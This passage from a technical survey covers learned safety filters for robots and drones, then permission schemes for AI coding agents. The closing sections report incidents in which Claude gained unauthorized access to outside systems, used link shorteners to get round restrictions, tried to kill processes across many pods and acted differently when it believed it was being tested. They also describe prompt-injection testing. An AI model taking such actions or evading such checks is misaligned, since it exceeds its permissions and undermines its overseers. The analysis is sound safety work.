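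The theory does not cover the pendulum result. The GP's error term depends on the state but not on the input, while the model's wrong mass and length also cause errors in the predicted effect of the motor. A given torque accelerates the real pendulum about 2.7 times as much as the model predicts. The filter still worked in this test, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

### Collecting the data that braking will need

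An error in the modeled effect of the input is especially hard to handle because the resulting uncertainty grows with the input. Suppose each extra m/s² of commanded braking raises the rate of change of h by 2 ± 0.6. Each extra m/s² then adds at least 1.4, so braking hard enough will satisfy the barrier condition. If the uncertainty is ±2.5 instead, each extra m/s² could lower the rate of change by 0.5, so braking harder makes the worst case worse.

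*Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) turns this comparison into a test. It uses a GP to learn only the error in the rate of change of h, a single number that depends on the state and the input. The GP's margin makes the quadratic program a second-order cone program, which a computer can still solve quickly. With one input, a solution certainly exists if the input's predicted effect on h exceeds the uncertainty in that effect. With several inputs, at least one direction must pass the same test.

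A car that only ever accelerates learns little about its brakes, so it can fail the test just when it needs them. Castañeda and colleagues' algorithm therefore checks at every step:

1. If the test passes comfortably, use the filter as usual and record data at regular intervals.
2. If it is close to failing, apply an input in the safest known direction and add the result to the data.

In one simulation, a car started 100 m behind another at 20 m/s, with a target speed of 24 m/s, while the car in front drove at 14 m/s. The minimum safe gap in metres was 1.8 times the following car's speed in m/s. With no earlier data, the algorithm kept the car safe by braking briefly from time to time, while the road ahead was still clear, to collect measurements. Without these measurements, the controller's optimization problem had no solution once the car got close, and the car came closer than the safe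 gap. With good earlier data, the extra braking was unnecessary.

This avoids the stall that kept the ledge closed, because the car can try its brakes where a poor result does no harm. Under the theorem, the car stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. The test must already pass at the starting state, so the car needs a decent model or a few measurements at the start. The theorem also assumes that the input can be arbitrarily large, so it covers uncertainty about the brakes but not brakes that are too weak.

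### Drones in the wind

An abrupt change, such as a gust, can make an estimate wrong within a fraction of a second. Bounds that only tighten, like those of Lopez and colleagues, cannot widen to allow for the change. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a large bank of candidate models and scores each by how well it predicted the last few steps. The filter enforces the barrier condition for every model whose score is within a tolerance of the best. Unlike Fulton and Platzer's method, it can bring back a rejected model as soon as that model predicts well again.

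In the main simulation, a drone carrying an unknown load that raised its mass by 30% flew between five pairs of obstacles in wind that reversed three times. The bank held 11,341 models, and the filter used the previous 0.1 seconds of data. The table covers 26 random starts.

| Filter | Safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% | 100% |
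| Robust adaptive | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Robust, fixed bounds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The robust filter was safe only because the drone climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back. The three other adaptive methods modeled every error as an outside force, although a load also changes the effect of the rotors. Part of LBA-CBF's advantage over them therefore comes from its better list of candidates.

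AL-Sunni and colleagues then flew a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, past an obstacle while a fan pushed it sideways. The quadrotor stayed safe in all eight flights when the filter used 250,000 candidate wind forces, but broke the safety limit in six of eight when the same filter used a fixed model. With the method, it also stayed safe while carrying a weight on a rope, and when they cut the rope in mid-air. On a small racing car with slippery plastic tyres, a controller using the method completed six laps, while the fixed-model version crashed.

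Eight flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 31%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only if at least one model in use does not overestimate safety, as measured by the barrier function h, and nobody can check this in flight. The hardware tests used only the best-fitting model at each moment. In simulation, keeping more models increased the typical minimum distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm.

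Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, train a neural network during flight and set the safety margin to the 90th percentile of its recent prediction errors, giving newer errors more weight. The filter runs 100 times a second, while slower processes update the margin ten times a second and the network twice a second.

A 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. It spent 0.38% of the time inside the forbidden distance, compared with about 53% for two versions of an older robust adaptive filter. A purely robust filter reduced this to 0.06%, but kept the quadrotor an average of 0.27 m from the limit instead of 0.16 m. When the network began training on 4 seconds of data instead of 20, violations rose to 1.43%.

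Those flights used a simpler margin than the one in Pan and colleagues' main theorem. In one simulation, the theorem's margin kept the robot 1.10 m from the obstacle on average, against 0.16 m for the simpler one. The hardware results are good evidence that learning reduces caution with a small loss of safety, but they do not test the theorem.

### When the filter has no solution

If no permitted input satisfies the condition, the program is infeasible and the solver returns an error. Some filters suppress this error by adding a slack variable, which relaxes the condition at a heavy penalty. Cheng and colleagues use a penalty factor of around 10¹², and the state may still drift a limited distance outside the safe set. The log should therefore record any positive slack as a safety event.

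What a filter does when its optimization program becomes infeasible matters as much as the infeasibility itself. In every collision in AL-Sunni and colleagues' comparison of adaptive filters, the program became infeasible near an obstacle and the software then passed on the original, unfiltered command. That is the worst available default, and a car should instead brake as hard as it can, while a drone should hand over to a backup policy.

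To find the cause, an engineer can solve the program again with the uncertainty margin set to zero. At 20 m and 10 m/s, the car needs −7 m/s² with the wide margin but can reach only −6. Without the margin it needs −5, so the cause is uncertainty, and braking tests at a safe distance would fix the problem. At 28 m and 14 m/s, the car is also at the edge of its safe set, but it needs −7 even with an exact model, so more data cannot help. Either the car needs stronger brakes or the barrier has to keep it slower. Obstacles on two sides can also produce constraints that can each be satisfied alone but not together.

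The engineer can track the gap between the strongest available input and the input the barrier condition requires. If this gap shrinks from run to run, the engineer can act before the solver fails.

### When the barrier itself is wrong

Every filter so far improves its model of the dynamics but leaves the barrier unchanged. Castañeda and colleagues design their barrier from the rough model and assume the barrier is valid for the real system. Suppose an engineer chose h = d − 2v assuming the car can brake at 6 m/s², but its worn brakes deliver only 4. At the edge of the safe set at 10 m/s, the car must slow at 5 m/s² to stay in the set, which it can't do. Even with a perfect model of the worn brakes, the filter would have no solution.

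The sign of this failure is that infeasibility persists or worsens as the uncertainty shrinks, and the remedy is a new barrier. With h = d − 3v, the car would have to slow at only 3.3 m/s² at the edge. *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez and Slotine, 2022) designs a barrier in advance for each possible model. The filter switches to the matching barrier as the parameter estimate changes, and an adjustment to the adaptation gain preserves the safety guarantee during these changes.

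A barrier can also be wrong even when the solver makes no error. If the map puts the wall five metres too far away, h stays positive until the crash. The engineer should therefore compare h with an independent measure of danger, such as a bumper sensor or a record of near misses. A near miss at a high value of h means the barrier is wrong, even if the model predicts well.

### Compared with a synthesized shield

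A barrier filter suits machines that need smooth commands at high speed. AL-Sunni and colleagues updated all 11,341 models in under a millisecond on a laptop processor. A synthesized shield for their drone would have to divide its positions, speeds and tilt angles into cells and allow or block whole actions. The barrier filter changes a command only as much as necessary and loosens gradually as the margin shrinks, whereas a shield keeps blocking an action until its risk estimate crosses a threshold.

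However, the filter checks only how fast h is changing now, so h itself must account for future dangers. A shield with a 100-step horizon can find a danger 100 steps away by searching the model, but a barrier covers that danger only if its designer anticipated it. Rules about sequences are also harder to express with a barrier. A synthesis algorithm accepts the water tank's three-second valve rule as written, but a function of the water level alone cannot express it.

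The filter also offers no general way to construct h. Cheng and colleagues assume that a valid safe set is available, but they call this a significant assumption and say that computing such a set is hard. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) automates this step by learning the dynamics, then a controller, and then a barrier. The training labels come from simulating backup manoeuvres in the learned dynamics. The paper has a theorem on how errors propagate between components, but if the learned model overestimates braking power, some states from which failure is unavoidable will still be labelled safe. Reed and Lahijanian's algorithm, by contrast, computed the satellite's safe region itself.

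## Learned safety critics and recovery policies

Nobody can draw up a transition graph for colour images of 48 by 64 pixels, or choose and check a barrier function over them, because each image contains 9,216 numbers. For robots that act on camera input or have many joints, practitioners often train a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate how likely each action is to lead to failure. Training requires only recorded experience with each failure labelled.

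### Turning failures into a threshold

Let c be 1 in a failed state and 0 in any other, and suppose an episode ends at the first failure. The critic estimates the discounted probability of failure after action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant failures count for less. The expectation assumes that the agent takes a now and then follows its current policy. For each recorded step from s to s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

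c + (1 − c) · γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the policy would choose in s′. A failed state gets the value 1, a state that leads straight to it gets γ, the state before that gets γ², and so on. The warning thus spreads backwards from each crash.

The critic acts as a shield if the agent may take only actions with Q(s, a) ≤ ε. It estimates the risk if the agent follows its current policy after the action, whereas the probabilistic shields at the start used the risk if the agent was then as cautious as possible. In the earlier chain of four gambles, an exact critic with γ = 1 and ε = 0.1 would allow only the last gamble, so the risk over the whole run would stay within the limit.

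Designers usually set γ well below 1, which limits how far ahead the critic can detect a crash. With γ = 0.65 and ε = 0.2, an inevitable crash four steps away has a value of 0.65⁴, or about 0.18, so the action passes because its value is below ε. An 18% chance of having already crashed would give the same value, so the value is not a plain probability.

### Recovery RL

Those settings come from a navigation task in *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), whose approach much later research followed. *Recovery RL* trains a task policy to earn reward and a separate recovery policy to reduce the critic's estimate of risk.

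1. Collect examples of failure before learning starts. For the navigation tasks, the researchers steered the agent into the nearest obstacle on purpose.
2. Train the critic and the recovery policy on these examples.
3. At each step, let the task policy propose an action. If its estimated risk is above ε, the recovery policy acts instead.
4. Store the result twice. The critic's record contains the action that the agent really took, while the task policy's record contains the action it proposed.
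5. Update all three networks and continue.

Any shield that overrides actions muddles the learning signal. The double record deals with this by letting the task policy learn that proposing a dangerous action triggers the recovery policy. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to guide its tip past obstacles using an overhead camera. They scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and about three times on the robot, where each method had three runs. But a method with a high ratio can still cause many violations. The researchers also tuned γ and ε separately for each task, and on a real machine that tuning would itself cause failures.

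Performance fell sharply without the initial training on examples of failure, but much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning after that training. For a task of pulling one block from a group, the initial data contained 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 were violations. Training on 1,000 steps, which would contain about 18 violations at the same rate, also worked well.

They also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened:

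| Task | Recovery policy that follows the critic | Recovery policy that plans with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Pulling out a block | 95% | 98% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen by camera | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

In the block task, the critic nearly always flagged the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not help. On the surgical robot, the critic missed every violation, so a better recovery policy would have made no difference.

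### Overestimating risk on purpose

A critic that errs should err towards caution. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build this into training by adding a term to the critic's loss:

α · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's own actions).

Minimizing this term raises the estimated risk of actions that the policy now tends to choose but that are rare in the data. A larger weight α raises it more. The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold.

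The method cut failures by up to half compared with earlier ones in five simulated tasks. A theorem also bounds the probability of failure after each policy update by

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the permitted probability, ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the average overestimate, δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε_C is the largest effect of the new policy's next action on risk. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400 times ε_C. Unless ε_C is tiny or the overestimate is large enough to cancel this term, the bound exceeds 1 and provides no guarantee.

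Bharadhwaj and colleagues report quite a few failures even with χ set to 0, because the critic is inaccurate early in training. Later in training, a high failure estimate for an untried action can also cause the same stall that kept the ledge off limits.

### Sorting actions by resemblance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADVICE, which replaces the estimate of future risk with a comparison. The agent first acts for 1,000 episodes without a shield. ADVICE then labels a state-action pair as unsafe if it led directly to a failure, and as safe if it reached a goal or began an episode. It leaves out all other pairs.

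A neural network then compresses each labelled pair into a short list of numbers. Training places pairs with the same label close together and pairs with different labels far apart. When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds the five nearest labelled examples and allows the action if at least K of them are safe, with K starting at 4. If it finds no safe substitute for a blocked action, it allows the blocked action anyway, which is a poor default for a shield.

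In simulated driving among obstacles, ADVICE had about half as many violations as other methods, including the conservative critic. The main plots show only violations from episode 1,000 onward, which excludes the unshielded phase. A shield trained with randomly placed obstacles also cut violations by more than half in a related task with fixed obstacles.

K is meant to rise when failures become more frequent and fall when the agent behaves safely. The printed rule compares the failure rate μᵣ over the last 3 episodes with the rate μ over the last 25. It raises K if μᵣ > μ + √(μ(1 − μ)) and lowers it if μᵣ < μ − √(μ(1 − μ)). A single failure after 24 clean episodes therefore raises K to its maximum of 5. The lower limit is above zero only when μ exceeds one half, so K can fall again only after more than half of the last 25 episodes have failed, and a long safe record never relaxes the shield.

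Bethell and colleagues prove that the chance of misclassifying an example shrinks exponentially as the gap between the safe and unsafe groups grows. They measure this gap on the training examples and assume Gaussian noise around it. This assumption does not cover a new kind of danger that the network places among the safe examples.

### How later methods compare

Recovery RL's critic outputs a single number, regardless of how many similar situations it has seen. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) train a critic that also estimates how much evidence supports its prediction. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. They tested this on a real robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector, with three three-hour sessions for each method. The recovery policy, trained on 200 human demonstrations, was the same throughout.

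| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 56 | 71% |
| Single-estimate critic with recovery | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, switching on risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, switching on risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from handing over control when the critic was unsure. The best version still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu claim no formal guarantee.

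Recovery RL's relabelling credits the policy being trained with the recovery policy's results. This biases updates in some popular learning algorithms, such as PPO, which assume that the policy being updated chose every action. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by leaving the recovery steps out of the policy's update while still counting their effect on later reward. On three simulated walking robots, its agent fell 21 to 255 times less often in training than one using plain PPO. On the robot with the weakest recovery controller, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, it reached the target reward in all ten runs, while a version of Recovery RL adapted to PPO never did.

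That comparison is weak evidence about critics, because both methods switched at the edge of a region that the designers had drawn by hand. The fall counts also exclude any falls during the recovery controller's training, which Daneshmand and colleagues did separately in simulation, where falls cause no damage.

### Starting from a cautious policy

Recovery RL needs examples of failure before it starts learning. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, tracks a cost allowance within each episode and starts instead from a cautious policy, which can come from a simulator or old data.

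SOOPER uses a critic's pessimistic estimate of future cost to determine when this policy takes over. It learns a model of the dynamics and adds λ times the model's uncertainty to the cost at each predicted step. The cautious policy therefore takes over sooner where the model is more uncertain. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the learner keeps control for longer.

Like Goodall and Belardinelli's agent, the learner trains inside the model. Whenever the cautious policy would take over, the simulated episode ends and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to collect. The learner therefore has a reason to stay in control only where it can collect more reward.

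The safety theorem assumes that:

- random disturbances are independent and Gaussian;
- the dynamics, rewards and costs change at limited rates, which the designer knows;
- the dynamics have a known RKHS norm bound, the number that Fiedler and colleagues found engineers cannot supply;
- the true dynamics lie within the model's uncertainty band;
- the cautious policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start, and from every state its expected cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy.

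The condition on the cautious policy is hard to satisfy. A policy that steers a car slowly around obstacles may be safe from the starting line but useless in a fast skid, when a more ambitious learner might hand over control.

Under these assumptions, the expected cost of every episode stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, although the cost of a single run can still exceed it. Regret is also sublinear, as long as the dynamics are not too complex. Many earlier guarantees covered only the final policy and allowed the policies used during learning to perform badly.

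The λ in the proof is very large. It is about 5,900 for γ = 0.99, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, a band of two standard deviations and a maximum cost of 1 per step. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 5.9 to the estimated cost of each step, and the cautious policy would almost always remain in control.

In the experiments, a group of neural networks predicts the next state, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies for five simulated tasks under altered dynamics, then continued learning under the true ones. SOOPER was the only method to stay within the cost limit throughout learning on all five. It also stayed within the limit when balancing a pole from camera images, and when its cautious policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task.

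They then trained a remote-controlled race car on the real track, where it made 60 decisions a second and had to get past three tyres to reach the goal. Over five repetitions, the car roughly doubled the reward of its cautious policy and kept the measured cost within the limit. This is good evidence that the method can limit average cost, but it provides little information about rare crashes.

### Compared with a synthesized shield

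Without data on the ledge, a robust shield blocks access to it, but a critic still outputs a risk estimate, which may be 0.01 only because of how the network extrapolates. SEVI's uncertainty estimate and SOOPER's penalty reduce this problem, but both are outputs of networks trained on the same data. *FAITH* (2026), which presents a method for robots with many joints, includes a supporting lemma about an ideal filter but states that the lemma is not a guarantee for the learned filter the robot uses.

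Safety critics need examples of failures to learn from, so they suit only tasks where failures are acceptable. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected 649 collisions by steering a surgical robot into plastic obstacles, which would be unacceptable with patients. Failures also become rarer as the agent improves, so the critic can forget them. To prevent this, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps unsafe examples in a separate store and continues training on them.

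As with false intervals in a robust shield, the learner tends to find and use dangerous actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe. Suppose the critic has an independent 2% chance of making this error on each of 100 dangerous shortcuts. The probability that it rates at least one as safe is then 0.87, and the learner needs to find only one. A recovery policy that only minimizes the critic's estimate has the same weakness. In the block task, it did much worse than one that planned with a learned model, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning made up for errors in the critic.

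In return, the designer needs no transition graph, barrier or proof. Shithil and Liu's critic evaluates an action in 2.6 milliseconds from two camera images and 19 other measurements, while Reed and Lahijanian's satellite shield took hours to compute. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that separating safety from the task need not reduce reward in the long run, because an agent trained behind a filter can eventually do as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The proof requires a filter that guarantees safety, but a learned critic doesn't provide that guarantee.

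### Testing a critic before relying on it

The basic test is calibration. An engineer sets aside whole episodes, including failures, groups their steps by the critic's estimate, and compares each group's average estimate with its average outcome. For a discounted critic, a step's outcome is γᵏ if failure came k steps later and 0 if none came. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) found that predictors working from camera images were typically overconfident, and that recalibrating them on separate data reduced the error.

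When failures are rare, a critic can be well calibrated on average and still miss every failure. If 1% of steps lead to failure, a critic that always outputs 0 is off by only 0.01 on average. The engineer should therefore also count the failures missed at the chosen threshold. If the critic catches all of 59 independent held-out failures, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar failures, but this test doesn't measure how many failures of other kinds it misses.

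Held-out data must also resemble the actions that the critic will judge. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a critic trained on a safety policy's own behaviour has had little training on the actions a task policy proposes. The engineer should test the critic on the current task policy's proposals and retest it as that policy learns. In a simulator, a program can also search for rewarding actions that the critic accepts, then carry them out to check whether they are safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) checked the actions its trained policies took and found that the critic had accepted a non-negligible fraction of the unsafe ones.

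Shithil and Liu's critic detected 82% of failing runs under the original conditions, but only 57% after they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. It still rarely raised false alarms, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have missed the decline. The engineer should deliberately vary lighting, objects and friction, and check that the uncertainty rises wherever detection gets worse. If it doesn't, the recovery policy will not take over when the robot needs it.

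A critic that predicts failures accurately may still prevent few of them. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) makes this point about language-model agents, using a critic that scored 0.936 at telling failing runs from successful ones on unseen tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The engineer therefore needs to test the complete system and record whether each failure followed a missed warning or an unsuccessful recovery. The engineer can then use the number of failures to compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate, as *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) does for its trained policies. The bound applies to the critic, policies and threshold used in the trial, so changing any of them requires a new trial.

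## Widening an AI agent's permissions as evidence accumulates

Companies now run software agents built on language models, and most of these agents have permissions instead of a computed shield. The agents act through tool calls, such as running a command, editing a file, opening a web page or sending a message. Permissions determine which calls an agent can make without a person's approval. Deciding when to widen them is difficult because the agent can build up a record only on actions that someone lets it take.

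### How permissions work

Developers usually combine several mechanisms:

- A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what the agent can reach.
- An allow-list names the tools or commands that the agent may use without asking.
- Under manual approval, the program pauses before each call and asks the user.
- Under automatic approval, a classifier checks each call, or the program skips the check altogether.

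People soon stop reading approval requests, which weakens manual approval, apparently the strictest of these options. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But real users also seem to save their attention for larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

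Allow-lists tend to grow until they allow almost anything. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands through. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node command, which in effect lets the agent run anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several plans. It is meant to block calls that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

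A sandbox protects only if its configuration is correct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports configuration errors that the company's models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic has added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

### How permissions widen in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action and instead step in when something goes wrong.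 They may also be attempting harder tasks, and people who distrust the agent probably give up long before session 750.

Users widen permissions as they grow comfortable, without counting failures, and these figures show nothing like a threshold. Users also carry their trust over from one model to the next. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

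Proposals for graded autonomy are meant to make these choices deliberate. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The roles range from directing all the work to only watching. They treat the level as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. They also propose third-party certificates stating how autonomously an agent behaves. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

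*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates what an agent may do from how independently it may do it. It defines levels that rise from observing to proposing actions, acting after approval, acting alone within set bounds, and finally delegating to other agents. A company using these levels still needs a count of evidence and a threshold to decide when an agent may move up.

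### A Markov model of an agent's behaviour

The closest technical relative of a shield is ProbGuard, first released as Pro2Guard. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build it as follows:

1. An expert defines the unsafe states and a few yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one state.
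2. The program records runs of the agent and counts the transitions between states. It adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that none has probability zero merely because it hasn't happened yet.
3. A model checker computes the probability of staying safe from each state.
4. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up this probability and intervenes if it is below a threshold. It either stops the task or adds a warning to the agent's instructions.

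For example, if the threshold is 0.9, an agent about to leave the kitchen with the stove on might have a predicted probability of 0.86, which is below the threshold, so it would receive a warning. In shield terminology, a threshold of 0.9 is a tolerance of 0.1.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
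|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the harm because it stopped the agent from doing most of the work. About 87% of runs ended with neither an accident nor a finished task. With warnings, the agent completed far more of the work, but one run in seven was unsafe.

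The same trade-off appeared in simulated driving. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, but it warned only once the predicted chance of a violation exceeded 70%. Its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. The false alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

ProbGuard models what the agent usually does next as a Markov chain, which has no actions to choose between. Like a safety critic, it therefore estimates the risk under the agent's current behavior. It can flag a dangerous state but, unlike a shield built from an MDP, it can't pick out the safe actions there.

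Each model is also based on little evidence. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario, but they calculate that bringing the household estimates within 0.1 of the true values with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. They acknowledge this shortfall and present the experiments as a test of usefulness, not as certification.

### The analogy, part by part

| Part of an adaptive shield | Counterpart in agent permissions | Counterpart in ProbGuard |
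|---|---|---|
| First shield | Sandbox and a short allow-list | Unsafe states and possible transitions, written by an expert |
| Counts | Log of runs and failures for each kind of task | Transitions in 30 recorded runs |
| Threshold | Highest acceptable upper bound on the failure rate | Lowest acceptable probability of staying safe |
| Resynthesis | Review of permissions after a set number of runs | None, because the model stays fixed during use |
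| Backup policy | Return to manual approval | Stop or warn |

Suppose a company lets an agent propose updates to the software packages it uses, and an engineer approves each one. After 300 updates without a failure, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a robot's clean runs. If the company tolerates a 1% failure rate, it can let the agent install these updates without approval. The agent gathered this evidence under supervision, which avoids the stall that kept the ledge closed.

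The bound is less reassuring when an agent makes many updates. At 1,000 updates a week, a 1% failure rate means ten bad updates a week, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The bound also covers only package updates, so the agent still has no record on database changes.

The failure count also depends on reviewers noticing failures. If they caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, 300 runs without a recorded failure would put an upper bound of about 7% on the true failure rate. Even a dedicated search can miss cases. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from a set of transcripts that the first scan left out. The company then searched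 about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

### Where the analogy fails

A shield's counts remain valid when the policy changes because they describe the environment, and the ledge is equally slippery under any policy. An agent's clean record, however, mostly describes the agent, which a model update replaces. The new model may well be safer. In a simulated replica of one of the security incidents, Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the model involved, though still at concerning rates. But nobody could have learned that from the old model's record, so after an update a company should return the agent to supervised work and start a new count.

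Shields also need a list of states and a label for the unsafe ones. ProbGuard's household version took about 200 lines of code to define both for a narrow set of chores. A coding agent's actions are harder to label because the same command can be harmless or disastrous. For example, uploading code is routine if the repository is private but may leak a company's secrets if it is public, so Anthropic's classifier now checks the destination first. Whenever the log omits such a fact, safe and unsafe actions are counted together.

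Most track records are too short to reveal rare, severe failures. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and to delete training jobs occupying hundreds of GPUs, but the classifier blocked it. If an agent does something like this once in 10,000 runs, it has a 97% chance of completing 300 runs without doing it. Ruling out that rate takes about 30,000 clean runs, and the harm from a single failure may outweigh the benefit of all those runs.

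The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble past ones, but an attacker looks for inputs unlike those the agent has already handled. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, made 720 such attempts against each of three Claude models with the classifier on, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But they consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times, and if repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the bound is closer to 4%. The testers had also optimized the attacks against an older model, so neither bound applies to an attacker who studies the current one.

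Finally, an agent may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. In the replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real use. A model can also be wrong about this. In all four real incidents, Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Test records can therefore make an agent look more or less safe than it would be in real use, and supervised runs on real work are better evidence.

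### A permission withdrawn

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes a less severe group of cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

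Anthropic nevertheless switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that access will stay off until the company has confirmed that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This resembles an alarm that blocks an action at once and allows it again only after a slower check.

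Anthropic's condition concerns the monitor, whereas a shield's threshold concerns the failure rate. An outsider could not check Anthropic's failure rate anyway because, as Rijo points out, the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case it described, but that is a weak test if the developers had already seen those cases. A better test would use cases they had never seen.

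The link-shortening cases also show a weakness of allow-lists. Each permitted tool may look harmless on its own, but the agent can combine two of them to do something neither was meant to allow.

### Earned permissions and fixed limits

The best argument for widening an agent's permissions based on its record is that requiring a person to approve every action works badly, because it produces hundreds of requests that nobody reads. Anthropic argues that such a requirement would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people should instead be able to monitor the agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its figures on inattentive approval support it. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those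 under the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap.

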